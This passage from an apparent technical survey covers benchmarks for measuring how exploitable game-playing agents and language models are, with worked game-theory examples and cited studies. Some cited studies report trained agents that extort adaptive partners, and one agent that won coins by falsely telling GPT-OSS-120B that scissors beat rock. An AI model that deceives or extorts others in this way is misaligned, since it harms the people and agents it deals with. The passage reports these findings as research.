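An agent that can't tell which group its partner belongs to will fall short of the benchmark however it plays. If 70% of row players come from the Bach city and follow its custom, and the rest play Stravinsky, the agent earns 0.7 on average by playing Bach and 0.6 by playing Stravinsky. The benchmark is the average customary payoff, 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 2 = 1.3. The agent therefore falls at least 0.6 short, even though nobody has taken advantage of it. An agent that recognised its partner's group could earn the full 1.3.

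### Unfair conventions

A convention can be unfair, and an agent that conforms to it is still scored as having lost nothing. In the Bach city, a column agent accepts a fifth of the total every time and gets a perfect score. The convention's survival isn't evidence that it is fair. Lewis's definition requires only that people prefer to conform when others do, and a column player prefers to conform because it would otherwise get 0. Schelling thought players may have to accept a focal point that favours the other side because they need to agree on something.

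A defender of the focal reference can reply that the score is meant to detect departures from expected treatment. A buyer who pays double the going price has been cheated, but one who pays the going price has not, even if that price is too high. The reply is reasonable for a single agent, which can't change the custom by itself. If it insists on Stravinsky in the Bach city, it gets 0 with everyone who follows the custom.

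The reply is weaker for a developer whose agents fill many of the column roles. Let s be the share of column players who choose Bach. A row player gets 4s on average from Bach and 2(1 − s) from Stravinsky, so Stravinsky is better once s falls below 1/3. A developer that supplied more than two-thirds of the column players could therefore get row players to abandon the old custom by having its agents choose Stravinsky. A score of zero omits a loss that this developer could act to reduce.

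Expectations can also shift because of exploitation. Suppose row players in the Stravinsky city start insisting on Bach and continue until column players expect it. The reference for a column agent falls from 2 to 1, and the score of an agent that always gives way falls from 1 to 0, although its payoff is still 1. An evaluator can guard against this by measuring what people expect before the agents are deployed and using the same reference in later tests.

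## What if each agent is measured against the outcome it reaches with copies of itself?

A focal reference requires evidence about what players expect of each other. A developer without such evidence can still measure an agent's self-play payoff, which is what copies of the agent earn when they play together. This is often easy to measure because many developers already train game-playing agents in self-play. But using it as the reference gives each agent its own benchmark, so the rankings depend on how well each agent performs with copies of itself.

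### Vulnerability

The vulnerability measure from MacQueen and Wright, which the first section introduced, can use this benchmark. In symbols, the vulnerability of player i in a combination of strategies s is

Vul(s, S′) = uᵢ(s) − min uᵢ(sᵢ, s′)

where the minimum runs over every s′ in S′, the set of strategies that the evaluator thinks the other players might use. With a self-play benchmark, the first term is what the agent earned with the partners it trained with.

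In the matching game from the first section, an agent's vulnerability is 1 if S′ includes partners that have learned the other action and 0 if it doesn't.

This measure shows how far an agent's performance could fall below what its developer saw in testing. It also doesn't require finding an equilibrium, which can be very slow in large games. In two-player zero-sum games, it equals ordinary exploitability if the agent plays both roles equally often. One copy's gain is the other's loss, so the copies average 0, and the value of the game averaged across the two roles is also 0. For example, an agent that always picks rock in rock-paper-scissors ties with its copy and loses 1 to paper, so its score is 1 on both measures.

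Copies may earn less once they are separated, because during training they can coordinate by reacting to the same history. Suppose two learners in the asymmetric Bach or Stravinsky game both choose Bach in half their rounds and both choose Stravinsky in the other half, averaging 3 and 1.5. If the developer then extracts only how often each player makes each choice, each independently chooses Bach half the time, and they average only 1.5 and 0.75.

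MacQueen and Wright compute the benchmark after this separation. A hostile opponent can limit the row player's payoff to 1 by playing Stravinsky, so the row player's vulnerability is 0.5, even though it earns 2 less than in training. To capture the whole drop, an evaluator should use the training payoff as the benchmark instead.

### Changes in the ranking

Let c(π) be what agent π earns when it plays with copies of itself. Its score is c(π) − f(π), where f(π) is again the floor payoff. A shared reference cancels when we compare two agents' scores, but c(π) doesn't, because it differs between them.

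The table applies this to the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. All figures are long-run averages per round, and the best-responding opponent is patient.

| Agent | Payoff with a copy | Score, hostile opponent | Score, best-responding opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Tit-for-tat | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Always defect | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Under this measure, always defect scores better than tit-for-tat against a hostile opponent, even though both earn 1 per round. Tit-for-tat scores worse only because it earns more with copies of itself. A shared reference of 3 would tie them at 2. Against a best-responding opponent, the two agents tie at 0 under this measure, although tit-for-tat earns 3 per round and always defect earns 1.

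Self-play references can also reverse a ranking. In the earlier game of Chicken, two drivers get 6 each if both swerve and 0 each if both go straight and crash. If only one swerves, that driver gets 2 and the other gets 7. A hostile opponent always goes straight.

| Agent | Payoff with a copy | Floor payoff | Score, self-play reference | Score, mixed equilibrium as reference (4.67) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
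| Always straight | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4.67 |
| Always swerve | 6 | 2 | 4 | 2.67 |

The driver that always goes straight gets a perfect score because it crashes into its copy as well as its enemies. It could have guaranteed 2 by swerving. Unlike an equilibrium payoff, a self-play payoff can fall below the security value, and then the score leaves out a loss that the agent could have avoided whatever its opponent did.

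The benchmark may also be higher than any equilibrium payoff. Two copies of an agent that always cooperates earn 3 each per round, but they aren't in equilibrium, because either could earn 5 by defecting. In a one-round Prisoner's Dilemma, two cooperators earn 3 each, while each player earns 1 in the only equilibrium.

Training agents to reduce this score would create a further problem, because an agent can lower it by doing worse with its copies. Suppose a developer modifies tit-for-tat only so that it recognises its copies and defects against them. Its score against a hostile opponent falls from 2 to 0, although it's no harder to exploit.

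Language models' self-play payoffs vary widely. In Cobben and colleagues' Prisoner's Dilemma scenarios, Claude 4.5 Opus scored 98% in self-play and Grok 4.1 Fast scored 2%. A self-play reference would therefore measure Claude against roughly the payoff of mutual cooperation and Grok against roughly the payoff of mutual defection.

The benchmark also depends on the type of game. *Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (2026) reports that copies of a model tend to do well in games like the Stag Hunt, where they need to choose the same action. They often do badly when they need to choose different actions, because two copies that reason identically have no way to decide which should give way. A low benchmark in such a game may reflect this difficulty, which would disappear with a different partner.

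*How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models with at least 32 billion parameters always cooperated in the Prisoner's Dilemma, both with their copies and with each other. A model with 8 billion parameters mostly defected, and every pairing of it with a larger model ended in mutual defection. With the payoffs used here, the larger model's payoff would drop from 3 with its copies to about 1 with the small model, while the small model's would stay near 1. The small model therefore looks more robust, although its own defection caused the mutual defection.

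### When self-play results carry over

MacQueen and Wright look for games with more than two players in which self-play produces agents with low vulnerability. They start with games that split into separate two-player games, one for each pair of players. The two payoffs in each of these smaller games add up to a constant, and a player's total payoff is the sum of its payoffs across them. Many learning algorithms reach a Nash equilibrium in these games, but an agent's equilibrium strategy may still fail against new opponents.

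The example game, Offense-Defense, has three players. Player 0 can relax or defend, while players 1 and 2 each attack either player 0 or each other. If player 0 defends, it gets 0 whatever the others do. If it relaxes, it loses β to each player that attacks it. If players 1 and 2 attack each other, the attacks cancel out. If player 1 attacks player 2 while player 2 attacks player 0, player 1 takes β from player 2, and the same holds with their roles swapped.

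In one equilibrium, player 0 relaxes while players 1 and 2 attack each other, and everyone gets 0. If player 1 alone switches to attacking player 0, it gains β from player 0 but loses β to player 2, so it has no reason to switch. But if players 1 and 2 both attack player 0, each gains β and player 0 loses 2β. Player 0's vulnerability is therefore 2β, all of which it could have avoided by defending.

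The agent is vulnerable because the equilibrium holds for the whole game but not within each pair. Player 1 would gain β by attacking player 0 if that were its only game. MacQueen and Wright call a game subgame stable to the extent that such gains are small. Suppose no player in any equilibrium could gain more than g within any one pair. Since the payoffs in a pair add up to a constant, an opponent can't take more than g from the agent there either. With n players, the agent has at most n − 1 opponents, so its vulnerability is at most (n − 1)g. In Offense-Defense, g is β and the bound is 2β, which equals the actual loss.

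Most games don't break up so neatly. If each player's payoff in the real game is always within h of its payoff in a game that does, and the stability condition also covers approximate equilibria, the bound becomes

(n − 1)g + 2h

The error h counts twice because it can affect both the benchmark and the floor. A similar bound applies if the opponents are restricted to strategies that self-play could produce, and then g and h need to be small only for those strategies.

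To see whether this could explain why self-play works well in poker, MacQueen and Wright tested a three-player version of Leduc poker, a small game with eight cards and two rounds of betting. They used the CFR+ algorithm to train agents 900 times from random starting points, in 30 batches of 30, and fitted a game of the simpler kind to each batch. On average, g was 0.004 and h was 0.009, which gives a bound of 0.026. The bounds were on average 2.51 times the largest loss that the agents in a batch suffered against one another, with a range of 1.89 to 3.05, so a typical worst loss was about 0.01.

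These are losses against opponents trained with the same algorithm, and the agents in a batch played fairly similarly, so the result gives little assurance about opponents that are hostile or were trained differently. MacQueen and Wright conjecture that the same structure explains the success of self-play in multiplayer Texas hold 'em, a game too large for them to check directly.

The result was the opposite in a tiny version of Hanabi, a cooperative card game. One player sees which of two hands the dealer has dealt and sends one of two signals to two teammates. All three get 1 if both teammates choose the action that matches the hand, and 0 otherwise. Different training runs settled on opposite meanings for the signals. Agents from different runs could therefore lose the whole payoff of 1 when they played together, and the bound was also about 1.

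### Welfare Diplomacy

An early attempt to measure both self-play performance and exploitability in language models used a variant of the board game Diplomacy. In the standard game, seven players command the armies and fleets of European powers, negotiate in private and try to capture supply centres. The first to hold 18 centres wins, and the others lose.

*Welfare Diplomacy* (Mukobi, Erlebach and colleagues, 2023) changes the game Diplomacy in three ways. Each winter, players receive points equal to the number of centres they hold minus the number of military units they have. The game ends after a fixed number of years, and each player tries to collect as many points as possible, whatever the others collect. Disarming therefore earns points but leaves a player more open to attack. *How Far Can Machine Translation Quality Take You?* (2026) uses a four-year version of the game to study how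 translation affects negotiation.

Mukobi and colleagues show that even a simplified version of the game has many equilibria. There are six or more players, and each starts with one centre next to a neutral one. All the players claim their neutral centres, wait until year k and then disband their units. If anyone departs from the plan, the others seize that player's centres. In a game of T years, this is an equilibrium for every k from 1 to T except T − 2, when a player could seize undefended centres too late for the others to retaliate. The earlier the players disarm, the more points they all get. If the map is changed slightly so that two players border the same neutral centre, some efficient equilibria favour one of them and some favour the other.

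A shared reference would require choosing among these equilibria and finding their counterparts in the full game. Mukobi and colleagues used self-play instead. They gave six language models the rules, the state of the board and the messages so far, and had seven copies of each model play ten-year games. They scored each model by the geometric mean of the seven players' average points per year, a form of Nash welfare.

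GPT-4 scored highest and Claude Instant 1.2 lowest. Only GPT-4 and Claude 2.0 beat players that moved at random. For an upper limit, the researchers wrote a policy that divides the centres almost equally and disarms in the first winter. Six players then hold five centres each and one holds four, which we calculate gives a score of about 4.84. The models scored lower when they couldn't exchange messages, so the self-play benchmark also depends on the communication the test allows.

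To measure exploitability, Mukobi and colleagues replaced one or two of the copies with exploiters. An exploiter begins by playing as GPT-4. Once the other players have ten or fewer units between them, or three years have passed, it switches to a conquest policy that other researchers had trained on standard Diplomacy. It returns to GPT-4's peaceful play when an exploiter holds more than ten centres or two years remain, so that it can disarm and collect points. The score is

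max over C of min over i in C of [points of i as an exploiter − points of i in self-play]

where C is one of five chosen sets of exploiters. For each set, the researchers take the gain of the less successful exploiter, and they report the largest result across the five sets.

This score measures how much exploiters gain over self-play, not how much their victims lose. If Germany collects 30 points in self-play and 40 as an exploiter, the gain is 10, whether the other six players lose 10 points in total or 60. A deviator that plays a true best response would gain nothing exactly when the copies are in equilibrium, so the score tests whether their peaceful arrangement is stable. It doesn't measure how much an agent would lose if the arrangement it relied on collapsed.

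A low self-play payoff reduces an agent's vulnerability but raises this score, because an exploiter can more easily improve on what the copies earned. In Chicken, an opponent facing always straight gains 2 by swerving instead of going straight, while an opponent facing always swerve gains only 1 by going straight instead of swerving. Always straight therefore looks more exploitable than always swerve on the gain measure and less exploitable on vulnerability.

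A single exploiter profited from the language models. Two exploiters conquered more of the map but scored lower because they had to share it. An evaluator who read the score as the victims' loss would conclude that the models were safer against two exploiters than against one.

The models rarely defended themselves. In one game against an exploiter playing Germany, GPT-4 playing England had lost a home centre and all its units, but still described Germany as upholding its non-aggression pacts. In another, GPT-4 playing Turkey lost every centre to Russia and kept counting Russia as a peaceful ally.

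The size of the gains is uncertain because Mukobi and colleagues played only one game with each set of exploiters. Taking the largest of five noisy results tends to exaggerate the score, but a better exploiter might have gained more. The models are all several generations old, so the results are mainly of historical interest, but they show how an agent can score highly in self-play with almost no defence against exploiters.

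### Agents trained to cooperate and tested against exploiters

*Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues, 2025) trains language models to avoid this weakness. It uses three two-player games, each lasting ten rounds. One is the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with the payoffs used here. In the other two, the players divide items that they may value differently.

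In the game called Trust-and-Split, each player privately receives rock, paper or scissors, and the two hands always differ. Each of ten coins is worth 10 to the player with the winning hand and 1 to the other. Each player sends a message and then claims some of the coins. If the claims total more than ten, the players share the coins in proportion to their claims. Two players average 50 each per round if they honestly give all the coins to whoever values them more, and 27.5 each if they always claim everything.

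Agents trained with ordinary reinforcement learning, each learning to maximise its own reward, became greedy in all three games. The researchers then adapted a method called Advantage Alignment, which reinforces choices that benefit an agent's partner when the agent has been doing well recently and discourages those choices when it has been doing badly. This teaches the agent to return favours and to retaliate. In half of the training games, on average, agents faced earlier versions of themselves instead of the current version.

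The table shows average payoffs in Trust-and-Split for these agents, for greedy agents and for cooperators trained to maximise the sum of both players' rewards. We calculated the losses.

| Agent | With a copy | Against a greedy agent | Loss, self-play reference | Loss, reference 50 | Loss, reference 27.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperator | 49.9 | 17.5 | 32.4 | 32.5 | 10.0 |
| Advantage Alignment | 41.6 | 26.2 | 15.4 | 23.8 | 1.3 |
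| Greedy | 27.5 | 27.5 | 0 | 22.5 | 0 |

Against a greedy opponent, Advantage Alignment agents earn only 1.3 less than greedy agents. This gap stays the same under both shared references but grows to 15.4 under the self-play reference, because the Advantage Alignment agents had learned to cooperate with their copies. The same happens in the second division game, which has no messages. Advantage Alignment agents average 109.8 with copies and 82.0 against a greedy agent, a loss of 27.8, while greedy agents earn 82.5 with copies and lose nothing.

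Piche and colleagues also trained new agents to earn as much as possible against a fixed agent, since a greedy agent isn't a best-responding opponent. Against GPT-OSS-120B at low reasoning effort, the new agent began to profit after about 50 training steps. GPT-OSS-120B accepted, for example, its claim that scissors beat rock and that it therefore valued the coins more. In a single run, another agent learned to exploit GPT-5 nano in a similar way. But agents trained against Advantage Alignment learned to cooperate, because cooperating earned them more than being greedy.

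This is better evidence of robustness than a good self-play result, though Piche and colleagues note that it gives no worst-case guarantee. Two of the eight Advantage Alignment runs ended in greedy play. A self-play reference would hide these failures, since a run that earns about 27.5 both with a copy of itself and against a greedy agent has a loss near 0. The method also failed in all three attempts to train another model, Olmo3 7B, with the same settings. The researchers always paired agents from the same numbered run, so the results for two Advantage Alignment agents don't show how agents from separate runs would perform together.

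*Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026) proposes a test for larger groups. A model produces one set of strategies meant to serve the group and another meant to serve the individual. The researchers mix the two in groups of 4 to 256 and record how total welfare changes as the selfish share grows. This shows how fragile a model's cooperation is when some of its own strategies are selfish, but total welfare doesn't separate the cooperators' losses from the selfish players' gains.

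Agents that keep adapting after deployment need a further test, because an opponent can influence what they learn. *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025) trained language-model agents that steered learning opponents towards outcomes that favoured the agents themselves. In other games, similar training led to an equilibrium that benefited both sides.

*Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (2026) found that agents trained against a partner that adapts during a match learned to extort it, taking a larger share of the reward. When two extorters played each other and continued to learn, they became more cooperative. An extorter's payoff against a copy of itself could therefore resemble a cooperative agent's, so an evaluator would need to pair an agent with other kinds of agents to tell which it is.

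## Can an evaluation avoid choosing a single equilibrium?

With a self-play reference, the evaluator doesn't have to search for an equilibrium, but every agent gets a different benchmark. Evaluators can also avoid defending one equilibrium as the right one by using a mathematical rule to pick one, reporting results for all the equilibria, using a benchmark that isn't tied to any one of them, or replacing the single score with two numbers. The calculations for small games in this section are our own unless we name a source.

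### NE-regret

Some games are too complicated to write down as a payoff table. Researchers can instead simulate matches between a list of strategies, record the average payoffs and analyse the resulting table as a game. Wellman, Tuyls and Greenwald (2024), in *Empirical Game Theoretic Analysis*, survey this approach and describe a way to evaluate a single strategy within it. The strategy's NE-regret is what a player loses by using it while everyone else plays their part in a Nash equilibrium. In the notation used earlier, the NE-regret of π at the equilibrium e is

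u(e) − u(π, e₋)

The first term is the same reference payoff as in equilibrium-relative exploitability. The second is what the agent earns against players who follow the equilibrium, rather than the floor payoff used in exploitability. These players neither try to hurt the agent nor adapt to it, so an exploitable agent can have an NE-regret of 0. In rock-paper-scissors, every strategy averages 0 against an opponent who plays each action a third of the time, so a player who always picks rock has an NE-regret of 0 but an exploitability of 1.

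Wellman and colleagues note that a game with several equilibria has a separate NE-regret measure for each. The running game has three such measures, listed below.

| Agent | NE-regret at both-Joint | NE-regret at both-Safe | NE-regret at the mixed equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always Joint | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Always Safe | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Security mix | 2.25 | 1.25 | 0 |

Always Joint ranks first of the three agents at the both-Joint equilibrium and last at the both-Safe equilibrium. This ranking can reverse, unlike a ranking by equilibrium-relative exploitability, because changing the equilibrium also changes the opponents. For example, Always Safe earns 1 against a firm that plays Joint and 3 against one that plays Safe.

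A high NE-regret is also hard to interpret. *Algorithmic Collusion at Test Time* (Luo, Schoepflin and Wang, 2026) uses NE-regret to compare pricing algorithms, where a high value may mean that an algorithm failed to cooperate with its rival or that the rival exploited it. The paper computes it at the equilibrium with the highest entropy, a common way to choose a single equilibrium.

### Choosing the equilibrium by its entropy

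Entropy measures how evenly a strategy spreads its probability over the available actions. It is zero if the player always takes the same action and highest if every action is equally likely. The usual argument for maximising it is that an even spread assumes as little as possible about what the players will do.

*Re-evaluating Evaluation* (Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues, 2018) used this rule in a method called Nash averaging. Two imaginary players each pick an agent from a pool, and the first player's payoff is the margin by which its agent beats the other player's. The method finds the maximum-entropy equilibrium of this zero-sum game, then scores each agent by its average result against opponents drawn from that equilibrium. Wellman and colleagues point out that ranking agents this way is equivalent to ranking them by NE-regret at the same equilibrium, since the reference payoff is the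 same for every agent.

Nash averaging is meant to stop duplicate agents from distorting the scores. Suppose three agents form a cycle like rock, paper and scissors, in which each beats one of the others by the same margin, so each agent's average result is 0. If someone adds a copy of one agent, the average falls for the agent that loses to it and rises for the agent that beats it. In Balduzzi and colleagues' example, these averages become −1.15 and 1.15, although nobody's play has changed. Nash averaging splits the duplicated agent's probability of 1/3 between the two copies, and all four agents still score 0.

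In two-player zero-sum games, the maximum-entropy rule selects exactly one equilibrium strategy for each player. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) explains that any mixture of two equilibrium strategies in these games is also an equilibrium strategy. Entropy can have only one maximum over a set with this property.

The running game's equilibria don't form such a set. If each firm plays Joint half the time, which is halfway between both-Joint and both-Safe, either firm would do better by playing Safe. The rule still selects one equilibrium, because only the mixed one has any entropy. But every strategy earns 1.75 against a firm that plays its part in that equilibrium, so NE-regret is 0 for every agent and can't distinguish between them.

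### Ratings from correlated equilibria

*Game Theoretic Rating in N-player general-sum games with Equilibria* (Marris, Lanctot and colleagues, 2022) avoids the problem with mixtures by using coarse correlated equilibria. A mediator draws a combination of actions from a publicly known distribution and recommends to each player their part in it. In a coarse correlated equilibrium, no player gains by committing to a fixed action before hearing the recommendation. Any mixture of two coarse correlated equilibria is also a coarse correlated equilibrium, so maximising entropy again selects a single equilibrium, and the rule works for any number of players and any payoffs.

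A strategy's payoff rating is its average payoff in the cases where the mediator recommends it. If the mediator never recommends a strategy, its rating is undefined. For example, when one strategy dominates all the others in a symmetric zero-sum game, the mediator recommends only that strategy in equilibrium, so every other strategy, from the second best to the worst, is unrated.

In the running game, the maximum-entropy coarse correlated equilibrium recommends Joint to both firms about 34% of the time, Safe to both 26%, and each of the two mismatches 20%. A firm told to play Joint then faces a partner who plays Joint with probability 5/8, so Joint's rating is 1.75. Safe's rating is 2.12.

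Marris, Lanctot and colleagues recommend a stricter version. They first calculate the largest loss the mediator can attach to the most tempting deviation, then maximise entropy among the equilibria that come close to that limit. Every strategy then has some probability and therefore a rating. In the running game, the mediator recommends both-Joint about 5/8 of the time and both-Safe about 3/8, with almost no mismatches. Joint's rating approaches 4 and Safe's approaches 3. Both versions give a unique answer, but they rank the two actions in opposite orders.

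### Duplicates in games that aren't zero-sum

Maximising entropy does not protect the ratings from duplicates outside two-player zero-sum games. Liu, Gemp and colleagues explain why in *Re-evaluating Open-ended Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025), using a method that starts with players who choose at random and gradually makes them more sensitive to payoffs. The players approach the limiting logit equilibrium, which is unique in almost all games.

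In the running game, the firms start by playing Joint half the time. Safe is the better reply to that, so they move towards both-Safe. Now suppose each firm's list of actions contains Joint twice, under different names. Firms that choose at random from the list start by playing Joint two-thirds of the time. Joint is then the better reply, so they move towards both-Joint, and the duplicate entry raises the reference payoff from 3 to 4.

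The remedy that Liu, Gemp and colleagues propose is affinity entropy, which first measures how similar each pair of strategies is and then treats exact copies as one. With two copies of Joint, played with probabilities x₁ and x₂, and Safe played with probability x₃, its simplest version is

1 − (x₁ + x₂)² − x₃²

as long as Joint and Safe count as completely different. This is highest when the copies of Joint have a combined probability of 1/2. The firms therefore start where they did without the duplicate and again move towards both-Safe.

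To test the method, the researchers built a game from 500 prompts and the responses of 17 language models. One player picks a prompt that separates the models, and the other two pick models to compete on it. The researchers then added copies of prompts on which the leading model, an early version of Gemini 1.5 Pro, did badly. Its rank fell sharply under Elo, a rating system based on average results, once they had added 250 copies. It stayed first under the ratings with affinity entropy, even with 500. Ordinary entropy also gave a unique equilibrium, but its rankings changed as the copies accumulated. The same Gemini model judged the responses, so the test is better evidence about how the ratings handle duplicates than about which model was best.

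This is harder to apply to exploitability because the similarity measure compares only the payoffs of the player who chooses between the strategies. Two actions that are equally good for that player count as copies even if only one of them hurts the other side.

In *Deviation Ratings*, Marris, Liu and colleagues (2025) handle duplicates differently. They look for the coarse correlated equilibrium in which the deviation with the largest gain gains as little as possible. They rate that deviation by its gain, which is zero or negative, and repeat the search for the remaining strategies. The ratings are unique, even though several equilibria may produce them. Copying a strategy only repeats an existing gain, so the largest gain doesn't change. The researchers prefer the strictest equilibrium because it is the most stable and strict equilibria tend to give higher payoffs.

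In the running game, this equilibrium recommends both-Joint 5/8 of the time and both-Safe 3/8 of the time, which gives each firm an average payoff of 3.625. A firm that commits to either Joint or Safe averages 1.75, so both actions have a rating of 1.75 − 3.625 = −1.875. The table compares this result with those of the other rules.

| Rule | Joint | Safe | Higher rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payoff at the maximum-entropy Nash equilibrium | 1.75 | 1.75 | Tie |
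| Payoff rating, maximum-entropy correlated equilibrium | 1.75 | 2.12 | Safe |
| Payoff rating, stricter version | 4 | 3 | Joint |
| Gain from deviating at the limiting logit equilibrium | −5 | 0 | Safe |
| Deviation rating | −1.875 | −1.875 | Tie |

### Why a unique answer may not be the right one

All five rules give a single answer in the running game, so giving a single answer doesn't make a rule correct. An evaluator has to choose a rule instead of an equilibrium, and that choice has similar consequences.

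Brandl and Brandt (2023), in *A Robust Characterization of Nash Equilibrium*, prove that the only rule that always gives an answer and meets three reasonable conditions is the one that returns every Nash equilibrium. A rule that narrows down this set but still always gives an answer must therefore break at least one of the conditions. The first is that if one action is a player's best whatever the others do, the player uses it with positive probability. The second is that players can divide probability between identical actions however they like, and that deleting a copy changes nothing else. The third, consistency, is that if the rule selects the same strategies in two games with the same actions, it also selects them when players choose before a coin toss decides which of the two games they are in.

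Choosing the equilibrium with the highest welfare violates consistency. Suppose two players get 3 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect, and a player who cooperates alone gets 0. In the first game, player 1 gets 4 for defecting alone, while player 2 gets 0 for doing so. In the second game, these two payoffs are swapped. The player who could get 4 always defects, so the other defects too, and mutual defection is the only equilibrium of each game. With the coin toss, either player gets 2 on average for defecting alone. This is less than the 3 they get if both cooperate, so mutual cooperation is also an equilibrium. It has the highest welfare, so the rule selects it instead of mutual defection, which it selected in both original games.

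An evaluator might reasonably defend this result of the highest-welfare rule, because the coin toss has made cooperation stable. The theorem shows that selecting an equilibrium has a drawback, but it doesn't establish which drawback to accept.

Their theorem doesn't directly cover ratings based on correlated equilibria, but those ratings can be arbitrary in other ways. In the asymmetric Bach or Stravinsky game, the equilibrium behind the deviation ratings recommends Bach to both players two-thirds of the time, which gives the column player an average payoff of 4/3. If we triple the column player's payoffs, the equilibrium recommends Bach to both only 40% of the time, and the column player averages 1.6 in the original units. The ratings are unique in both cases, but the benchmark depends on the choice of payoff units, which doesn't affect how anyone should play.

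Deviation ratings also leave out how much an agent stands to lose, which is part of what exploitability is supposed to measure. Marris, Liu and colleagues prove that the ratings don't change when a player receives a bonus that depends only on what the others do. This is a sensible property for a measure of incentives. But the bonus of 6 whenever the other firm plays Safe raises always Joint's floor against a hostile opponent from −2 to 4, while its deviation rating stays at −1.875.

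### Reporting every equilibrium

An evaluator who doesn't want to select an equilibrium can report the lowest and highest scores that any reference would give. In the running game, the reference payoff can be anything from 1.75 to 4, so each agent's range is 2.25 wide.

| Opponent | Agent | Range of scores | Exploited? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile | Always Joint | 3.75 to 6 | Under every reference |
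| Hostile | Always Safe | 0.75 to 3 | Under every reference |
| Hostile | Security mix | 0 to 2.25 | Depends on the reference |
| Best-responding | Always Joint | −2.25 to 0 | Under no reference |
| Best-responding | Always Safe | −1.25 to 1 | Depends on the reference |
| Best-responding | Security mix | 0 to 2.25 | Depends on the reference |

The verdict is the same under every reference equilibrium if the agent's floor is below the worst equilibrium payoff or at least as high as the best one. For the three verdicts that depend on the reference equilibrium, the evaluator has to justify the choice.

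To compare two agents, an evaluator should calculate the difference between their scores at each equilibrium and report the range of that difference. Checking whether the agents' separate ranges overlap can mislead readers. Against a hostile opponent, for example, the ranges for always Safe and the security mix overlap between 0.75 and 2.25, but always Safe scores exactly 0.75 worse at every equilibrium because both agents are measured against the same reference.

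The difference also shows whether a normalised ranking is reliable. For agents P and Q from the earlier example, the difference in average proportional loss changes sign between both-Joint and both-Safe, so the evaluator shouldn't claim that either agent is less exploitable on this measure.

Ranges become less useful as the number of equilibria grows. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with patient players, tit-for-tat's score against a best-responding opponent ranges from −2 to 4/3, so we can't tell whether the opponent exploits it. The range for an agent that always cooperates is also wide, from 1 to 13/3, but it is entirely positive, so it still shows that the opponent exploits the agent.

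Finding the ends of the range can also be hard, since it means finding the agent's best and worst equilibria. If the payoff table is small enough, an evaluator can use linear programming to compute outer limits from the set of coarse correlated equilibria. This set includes every Nash equilibrium, so a verdict that holds for the whole set holds for every Nash equilibrium. In the running game, the limits are again 1.75 and 4.

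### An equal share

Some games have a natural benchmark that doesn't require choosing an equilibrium. *Securing Equal Share* (Ge, Wang et al., 2024) studies symmetric games with more than two players and a fixed total payoff, such as poker or mahjong with random seating. If n players divide a total of C, the benchmark is C/n each. Players also get C/n on average in every equilibrium where they all use the same strategy, because their average payoffs must be equal and add up to C.

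Their main example is a three-player vote in which each player chooses 0 or 1. If all three agree, each gets 0. Otherwise, the two in the majority get 1/2 each and the one in the minority gets −1. The equal share is 0. Everyone choosing 0 is an equilibrium, and so is everyone choosing 1, but an agent that follows one gets −1 if its two opponents follow the other.

No strategy can guarantee the equal share in this game. If the two opponents both choose whichever option the agent is less likely to take, the agent averages −1/2 at best. Every agent therefore has an exploitability of at least 1/2 against hostile opponents when the reference is 0. Like the premium in the running game, that 1/2 isn't evidence of a flaw in the agent.

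According to Ge and colleagues, an agent can secure its equal share if all its opponents use the same strategy and change it slowly enough for the agent to learn it. If either condition fails, there are games in which no method can secure that share. The researchers argue that the conditions are realistic on large gaming platforms, where opponents come from a big pool of players. The agent must still observe its opponents, which an agent trained from scratch by self-play doesn't do. In the voting game, such an agent may learn to choose 0 and then meet a population that chooses 1.

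The equal share works as a benchmark because the total is fixed and no player has a better claim to it than another. The running game is also symmetric, but its total can be −1, 6 or 8, so the evaluator would have to decide which total the firms should divide. That amounts to choosing between both-Safe and both-Joint again.

### Doing as well as some efficient equilibrium

Loftin, Bandyopadhyay and Çelikok (2024), in *On the Complexity of Learning to Cooperate with Populations*, use a benchmark that does not specify how the players should divide the gains from cooperation. Two agents count as compatible if both do nearly as well as they would in at least one Pareto-optimal equilibrium, meaning a Nash equilibrium that no other Nash equilibrium improves on for both players.

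Both-Joint is the only Pareto-optimal equilibrium in the running game, so two firms that play Safe fail the test. In the asymmetric Bach or Stravinsky game, both-Bach and both-Stravinsky are Pareto-optimal, and a pair passes if it reaches either. Two players who each insist on their preferred concert get 0 and fail. The test therefore counts missed cooperation as a failure, and the evaluator does not have to choose a welfare function.

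But a pair that tosses a fair coin to choose the concert fails this test, even though the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky welfare functions both select that outcome. The players average 3 and 1.5, so the row player gets less than when both choose Bach, and the column player gets less than when both choose Stravinsky. Including correlated equilibria in the benchmark would let the pair pass. The test is also lenient when every equilibrium is bad. In the one-round Prisoner's Dilemma, mutual defection counts as Pareto-optimal here because there is no other equilibrium to compare it with.

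To turn the test into a score for one agent, an evaluator could use the Pareto-optimal equilibrium with the lowest payoff for that agent as the benchmark. In Bach or Stravinsky, the benchmark would be 2 for the row player and 1 for the column player. An agent that always yields to a best-responding opponent would score 0 in either role. This benchmark never counts an efficient division as exploitation, so it is a poor choice for detecting agents that concede too much.

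Loftin and colleagues apply a similar idea to the partner. Their "altruistic regret" is the partner's payoff in the Pareto-optimal equilibrium that is worst for the partner, minus what the partner actually gets. They expect outcomes that are good for the partner to be good for the agent too. This expectation is plausible in a game like the running game, but not in Bach or Stravinsky. There, a column agent that always yields gives its partner 4, which is 2 more than the benchmark, but gets the lower of its own two equilibrium payoffs.

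They also prove that knowing a population is rational and cooperative isn't enough for an agent to cooperate with its members. The agent also needs to have observed how they coordinate, since they may rely on arbitrary conventions. A newcomer may therefore fail to reach the benchmark because it lacks information rather than because it reasons poorly.

### Reporting welfare alongside incentives to deviate

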